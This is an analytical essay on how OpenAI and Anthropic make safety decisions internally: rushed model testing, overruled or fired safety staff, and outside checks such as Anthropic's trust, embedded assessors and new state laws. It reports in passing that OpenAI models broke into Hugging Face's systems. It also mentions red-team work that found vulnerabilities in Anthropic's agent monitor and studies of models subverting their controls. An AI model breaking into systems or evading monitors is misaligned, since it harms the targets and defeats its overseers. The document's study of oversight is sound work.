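In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of a new model, GPT-4o, into a single week to meet the May launch date its leaders had set. One person told the paper that staff had been invited to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe, and said "we basically failed at the process". A member of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, said the team had enough time and completed the tests, but was rethinking its approach. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful.

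The *Wall Street Journal* added in September that safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o, worked up to twenty hours a day and couldn't double-check their results. People familiar with the project told the newspaper that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment rated its persuasion risk as medium, which permitted release. Seven months after the *Journal*'s report, the company dropped persuasion from its framework, although no evidence connects the two events.

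Testers made similar complaints in April 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to assess new models, compared with several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had found some dangerous abilities only two months into testing. The testers blamed competition for the shorter tests. OpenAI said automation had made them possible, but it may not have replaced the slow probing that had revealed those abilities.

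In these reports, executives chose a date and the testers worked around it. The people applying the policy therefore had less chance of finding a problem, even though the policy could look as strict as before. Nobody in the reports describes a negotiation over the framework's wording.

### People who were never asked

OpenAI's directors didn't know in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner, a former director, revealed this in a May 2024 interview and said Altman had misled the board about safety processes "on multiple occasions", Fortune reported. Altman has disputed much of the former directors' account.

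Hagey's *Wall Street Journal* article also reports that Altman told Murati the legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need to go through the joint safety board with Microsoft. When she checked with the company's top lawyer, he said he hadn't told Altman that.

Much of the case against Altman reached the board secondhand. Sutskever wrote a long memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, and he testified that much of his evidence came from Murati. He hadn't checked some of it with the other people involved, and said the experience had taught him how important firsthand knowledge is. Anonymous accounts call for similar caution, since several sources may be repeating one person's story.

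### What Anthropic's staff said about the old promise

Anthropic's employees have complained less in public, and some of the most useful evidence about their views comes from outside the company. Oliver Habryka, the critic who thought Anthropic should never have published its old safety policy, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He had asked them about what he saw as a broken promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Many denied that Anthropic had broken it. In almost every conversation, they contrasted any such vague promise with the safety policy, which they called an explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

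Some said that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more, but Habryka reports that none of them said the policy depended on other companies adopting similar ones.

These are one critic's recollections, and the employees may have overstated how firm the policy was because they were defending their employer against an accusation. When another critic complained about a broken promise, Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims. But he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what, and he couldn't recall hearing such promises himself. Both accounts could be right, since Karnofsky worked on the policy and people may have spoken about it more carefully around him.

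If Habryka remembers correctly, the policy had plenty of support, but many of the people who believed in it misunderstood how easily the company could change it.

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026, two weeks before the company dropped the promise. His letter, quoted in NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026), warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises" of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions, and that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. His unease is more interesting because he had helped to build the defences against bioterrorism that Karnofsky considers the old policy's main success, but he gave no example of a decision that had gone wrong and didn't blame any department.

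Many commentators suspected that a compromise on safety had driven him out. He doesn't say so in his letter, and the timing is weak evidence, because several senior people left AI companies that week for different reasons. Two of them left OpenAI after disputes that weren't about catastrophic risk. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that one researcher quit over advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI also fired a safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

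### A resignation over the race

Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and blamed competition. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

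Coxon's account of OpenAI resembles Shlegeris's imaginary company, where a few worried people work among many who aren't. His account of Anthropic fits the dilution argument much less well. If most people there already fear a catastrophe, they shouldn't need to weaken a policy to win over sceptical colleagues, but they may still weaken it because they fear losing.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed up parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior an employee is, the more concerned they are. He thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

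In Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals. He predicted that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. Because he had been there for only four months, he had missed the argument over the 2026 rewrite, and his account is better evidence of the company's mood than of how it makes policy.

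### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. According to Constantin, nobody disputes that OpenAI assigned biological risk and hacking to senior staff within existing teams. Nobody seems to have lost a job. OpenAI added that the leaders of this work and of the work on self-improving AI all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin's original article concluded that no single team now had a full view of the risks, but OpenAI could answer that Jain has one.

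The arrangement was already partly in place in April 2025, when the head of Preparedness stepped down and OpenAI described the work as spread across several teams, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company also merged safety with research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as Johannes Heidecke left. OpenAI calls the latest change a deeper integration of safety into development, according to Calcalist.

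Integration could help or hurt. A biosecurity specialist who sits with the researchers building a model may hear about a problem months earlier and find it easier to get a fix adopted. But the specialist may also depend on those researchers' goodwill and on a manager who wants the model finished. A separate team can object less awkwardly but is also easier to ignore. There is no sign that OpenAI asked the staff it reorganised for their agreement.

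### Open disagreement, and its price

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training partly in response to such concerns. The break-ins alone would probably have been enough reason to pause, so the petition's effect is hard to judge.

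Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "pacing", according to a letter that she and two colleagues wrote in October. OpenAI used the word in the title of its August announcement about pausing work, and Amodei used it for his essays on slowing down. This is one of the better signs that staff had some influence on how their leaders talked about the problem, though executives can adopt a word without changing their minds.

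OpenAI had already fired Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni when they wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. They wrote that staff had been able to disagree openly and had been encouraged to consult independent safety organisations. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The three also said that they had followed the working norms of the time, that they hadn't leaked a story to The Information, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

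According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Outsiders can't tell whether they did without seeing the evidence. The researchers also had a reason to describe the old culture warmly, because their dismissal looks less fair if their conduct was normal at the time.

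OpenAI had fired two other safety researchers over alleged leaks in 2024. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn* discusses an interview with one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner. He said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with outside researchers, which he considered normal practice. He had also received a warning for sending directors a memo about poor security, and said the company had asked him whether his team was loyal. Both groups of researchers say they got into trouble for doing what colleagues commonly did. Even if OpenAI was right each time, a cautious employee might decide to raise fewer concerns.

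### Who can speak, and what they leave out

In June 2024, eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a "right to warn". Six signed anonymously. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because those laws focus on illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks from AI weren't yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to create an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

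Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details of what had alarmed them. This might be because of their confidentiality agreements or because they had no dramatic secrets to reveal.

OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten former employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat in May 2024 after it became public. That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had forbidden criticism, and said it wouldn't enforce those clauses.

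People who resign in protest are not typical, since most of their colleagues saw similar things and stayed. Some also join a rival, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested, which makes him more credible about Anthropic, but he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Staff who stay have their own reasons to be positive, including friends, unfinished work and company shares. Nolan thought Anthropic's value could approach $2 trillion. Hubinger and Marks criticised the industry's readiness while still working in it, so their views deserve some extra weight. Even so, a company that markets itself as more careful than its rivals may lose little when its employees say they are worried.

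### Counting the accounts

The table sorts fourteen accounts by what they mainly describe. It includes Karnofsky's account of the 2026 rewrite but leaves out both general opinions about risk and the disputes over advertising and erotica.

| What the account describes | Accounts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Staff persuading colleagues or leaders | Karnofsky on the 2026 rewrite; the "Pacing the Frontier" petition | 2 |
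| Departments arguing until an executive ruled | Murati's role at OpenAI | 1 |
| Staff forcing a board to reverse itself | The November 2023 letter | 1 |
| Safety staff overruled or dismissed | Leike; Aschenbrenner; the GPT-4o testers; Korbak and colleagues | 4 |
| Safety staff worn down | Kokotajlo | 1 |
| People misled or never asked | Toner; Murati on GPT-4 Turbo | 2 |
| Pressure, with no particular decision | The 2025 testers; Sharma; Coxon | 3 |

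Only two of the fourteen accounts, Karnofsky's year of persuasion and Murati's adjudication, describe anything like a search for consensus. Nobody in either case says that a product or commercial department could block a safety rule. Six accounts describe executives overruling safety staff, dismissing them or acting without telling people who should have known, and Murati's case also ended with an executive's decision. All seven come from OpenAI, so they provide little evidence about Anthropic and almost none about Google DeepMind.

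The count probably exaggerates how often executives decide alone. If the chief executive overrules a researcher, the researcher may resign and write about it, and journalists will want the story. But a researcher who agrees with a product manager on a slightly weaker rule has no reason to resign, and may not even remember it as a compromise.

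## Arrangements that bypass internal agreement

Outsiders seldom learn when a company's departments quietly settle on a weaker rule. They may learn more by watching what happens when someone who doesn't need the departments' goodwill gains a say in safety decisions. Several arrangements of this kind began or grew in 2026. An outsider could become a veto player, whose agreement the company needs, or could change the default outcome when people inside the company disagree. Most of the new arrangements only let outsiders examine the company and publish what they think.

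| Arrangement | Can an outsider block a release? | Can an outsider change the policy? | Can an outsider publish a view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sometimes, by refusing to approve a Risk Report | Not directly | It can request an outside review |
| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | No | No | Yes, without confidential details |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No | No | Yes, within agreed limits |
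| State laws | No | They require a framework but leave its strictness to the company | Companies must publish their frameworks |
| White House commitments | No such power announced | Minimum standards for internal controls are due in January 2027 | Depends on the auditor's terms |

### Anthropic's trust and its reviewers

In version 3.2 of its policy, from April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Without such a request, the company must arrange a review only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits important information. The trust can declare on its own that the omissions are serious enough to require a review. Version 3.2 also requires regular briefings for the trust.

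Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They see almost the whole report and can publicly criticise the company's reasoning and what it removed from the public version. However, a review that the trust requests may stay private.

These reviews do not delay a model's release. Under Anthropic's procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a report before it goes to the board and the trust. Reviewers receive it up to a week after the board and trust do, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes reviews will eventually be finished before the board and trust see the report, but for now it goes ahead by default while reviewers are still reading.

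The trust can block a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose. Whether it does is a question of interpretation, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides those questions, even though the trust would be checking that officer's own decision. The veto may also come after customers have started using the model, because Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each model.

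The compulsory review applies when a model crosses the AI research threshold. It is unclear whether Anthropic's November declaration triggered it, because the declaration was about the company's overall progress, not a particular model.

### Why Anthropic was slow to require outside review

Karnofsky explained in February 2026 why the new policy required outside review only at such an extreme level of capability. He thought the stakes were high because a reviewer sees very sensitive information and gains the credibility to speak about it publicly. If the reviewer is unreasonable, the company can't easily respond without revealing that information.

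Anthropic had also tried external review only once, on one of the four dangers in its first Risk Report. Karnofsky expected trouble finding reviewers who were both expert and independent. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the small field of AI safety, and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to review the company. He thought government agencies were unlikely to want to comment publicly on a particular company.

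He hoped that a commitment with a distant start date would push Anthropic to practise and would show potential reviewers that they would have work. He conceded that the requirement should ideally start somewhat earlier, and said the drafters had chosen the later date partly because they ran out of time.

Anthropic has since gained some of that experience. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The company had also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Karnofsky's worry about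 donations may grow, though, because Anthropic's share sale has made it easier for many employees to become rich.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside a company's offices and examines systems that outsiders can't test over the internet. OpenAI had its first such visit after the Hugging Face break-in, when two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at its offices. Charnock and colleagues note that the visitors couldn't query the model involved and left much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

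In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

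The terms leave OpenAI with a good deal of control. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce keeps editorial control, takes no payment, and can disclose which requests OpenAI refused, but it says its access isn't "employee-like".

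Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected most to the limits on talking to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

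These limits matter a lot for questions about internal bargaining. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that a manager had shelved a safeguard, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or the team established it independently. But Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell well short of what Altman had promised. He was less sure about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thought its role looked a lot like contract work.

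Even so, assessors have more freedom than some earlier evaluators. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Now OpenAI can request redactions from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The assessors can't stop a release, but they can inform people who might. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), safety is the only area where the nonprofit kept full control after OpenAI's restructuring. A worrying report could therefore bring a body with stronger veto power into a dispute that executives would otherwise settle themselves.

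### What the laws and the White House require

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but none requires state approval before a company releases a model. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027. New York will require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), a small sum for Anthropic or OpenAI.

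An Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, not whether its framework is strict enough.

Under these laws, a company whose departments can't agree on a framework can no longer go without one. This doesn't necessarily help the safety team. In the earlier worked example, product, research and safety staff wanted policies of 3, 5 and 8, and all had to agree. If the alternative was no policy, safety staff could get a 6. Now suppose the law demands a policy but accepts one as weak as a 1. Product staff prefer a 1 to no policy, so they will refuse anything above 5. If product staff write the draft, they will propose 3 in either case, and the law helps only if its minimum is above 3.

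A duty to comply also gives the company's lawyers a reason to cut ambitious promises. Missing a goal would once have caused embarrassment, but now it could lead to a fine or a bad audit. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its safety policy, which may leave it freer to set goals it isn't sure it can meet.

Companies signed the voluntary White House commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic describes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

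A safety team created to meet this deadline would add another group to the internal discussion, not bypass the need for agreement, and its influence would depend on whether it could refuse anything. The auditors' influence will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish. OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as part of meeting these commitments, which suggests that a company can satisfy them without giving any outsider a veto.

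### No release without approval

A company could also change its own rules so that the more cautious option is the default when staff disagree. For example, it could hold back every model until named people approve it. OpenAI already does something similar during training. If suspicious activity is detected, its teams are expected to pause training unless they can quickly show that the alarm was false.

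Suppose three reviewers independently assess a dangerous model, and each has a 70% chance of recognising the danger. If the company releases the model unless all three object, it goes out about 66% of the time, but if the same reviewers must all approve the release, it goes out less than 3% of the time.

The stricter default also holds back some safe models. If each reviewer independently has an 80% chance of approving a safe model, all three will approve it only about half the time, whereas under the looser default it would almost always be released. In practice, reviewers read the same test results and tend to make the same mistakes, so the two defaults would differ less than this.

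This design works only if it covers every model. If a company requires approval only for models it has already judged dangerous, people who want a quick launch can argue about that earlier judgement instead. The reviewers also need some protection from dismissal, because a chief executive who can quickly replace a reluctant reviewer with one who will approve the launch still controls the decision.

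### Making rules harder to loosen than to tighten

Another design is to let a majority tighten the policy but require everyone's consent to loosen it. In the worked example, growing danger moved the three groups' preferred levels of strictness to 5, 8 and 10, but product staff kept the policy at 6. Under this rule, the other two groups could raise it to 8. But if the danger then passed and the preferred levels returned to 3, 5 and 8, safety staff could keep the policy at 8 indefinitely.

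Anthropic has only mild versions of such arrangements. It tries not to lower safety goals that it can't meet, and it promises to try hard to ensure that lasting changes to the safeguards described in a Risk Report don't significantly increase the risk.

People would argue about which changes count as loosening. Anthropic described its April 2026 change to the AI research threshold as mostly a clarification, although the change made the threshold harder to cross. A rewrite that drops one promise and adds a new kind of report is even harder to classify. The company could let the trust decide which changes count as loosening, which would make the trust a veto player over the policy's text for the first time.

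A more serious problem is that a formal rule against loosening would encourage drafters to start with a weak policy. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat later loosening as dishonourable, and a formal rule would discourage ambition even more. A company could reduce this problem by letting the board loosen a rule for six months, after which the old text returns unless the trust agrees to extend the change. Drafters could then correct a mistake quickly, but a temporary concession would not become permanent just because one department liked it.

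### The effect on staff goodwill

The general objection to imposed rules is that staff will follow them grudgingly. This is a problem for outside assessors, who depend on employees to explain the systems and point out weaknesses. An employee who sees the assessor as a spy will answer only the question asked. Assessments also take time, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they can slow or displace other projects.

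But an assessor with good access can also catch grudging compliance, for example by reading the results of a required attack on a model and seeing whether the attempts were feeble. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This gives staff a reason to cooperate, though it also means the public learns of the problems later.

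Karnofsky suggests that outside pressure and staff commitment can work together when committed employees at one company do something useful, outsiders notice, and other companies feel they have to match it. This works only for things outsiders can see, which is a good argument for letting assessors publish in detail. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, and say serious concerns should go to the board and, if nobody resolves them, eventually to the government.

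### What these changes could reveal

If safety policies become stricter after outsiders gain power, while competition and incidents stay the same, the need for internal agreement was probably keeping those policies weaker. But competition and incidents did not stay the same in 2026. OpenAI accepted embedded assessors after its models had broken into another company, after Anthropic had promised to accept such assessors, and after both companies had signed the White House commitments. If OpenAI's policies tighten this winter, any of these developments could be the cause.

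The trust's new powers are a slightly better test, because they don't change what Anthropic's rivals may do. Anthropic has revised its policy twice since April. One revision narrowed the AI research threshold, and neither clearly strengthened a safeguard. This is only weak evidence that internal agreement wasn't the obstacle, because the trust gained power over reviews, not over the policy's text.

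The Illinois law will allow another comparison, because companies must publish frameworks from 2027 but don't face audits until 2028. Their rivals will be under the same law in both years. If several companies weaken their promises just before the first audit, they were probably promising more than they were doing. If they instead improve their practice to match the text, someone inside was probably neglecting rules that the company could have followed.

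These tests are all hard to interpret because an outsider with real power bypasses the executives as well as the staff. If the trust could rewrite the policy and promptly made it stricter, the old version might have been weak because the head of product had objected, or because the chief executive had never wanted anything stronger. The approval rule could help distinguish these explanations. If a chief executive gave safety staff a real veto over releases and the company then held back many more models, the earlier releases had probably depended on overruling or ignoring those staff.

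Embedded assessors could look for more direct evidence by reading the drafts of a safety framework and the comments on them, then asking the people who wrote it what they took out and why. The four assessments at OpenAI focus on models, training and monitoring, and none is about how the framework was drafted. To cover that, assessors would need only access to the documents and permission to publish their contents, not the power to block anything.
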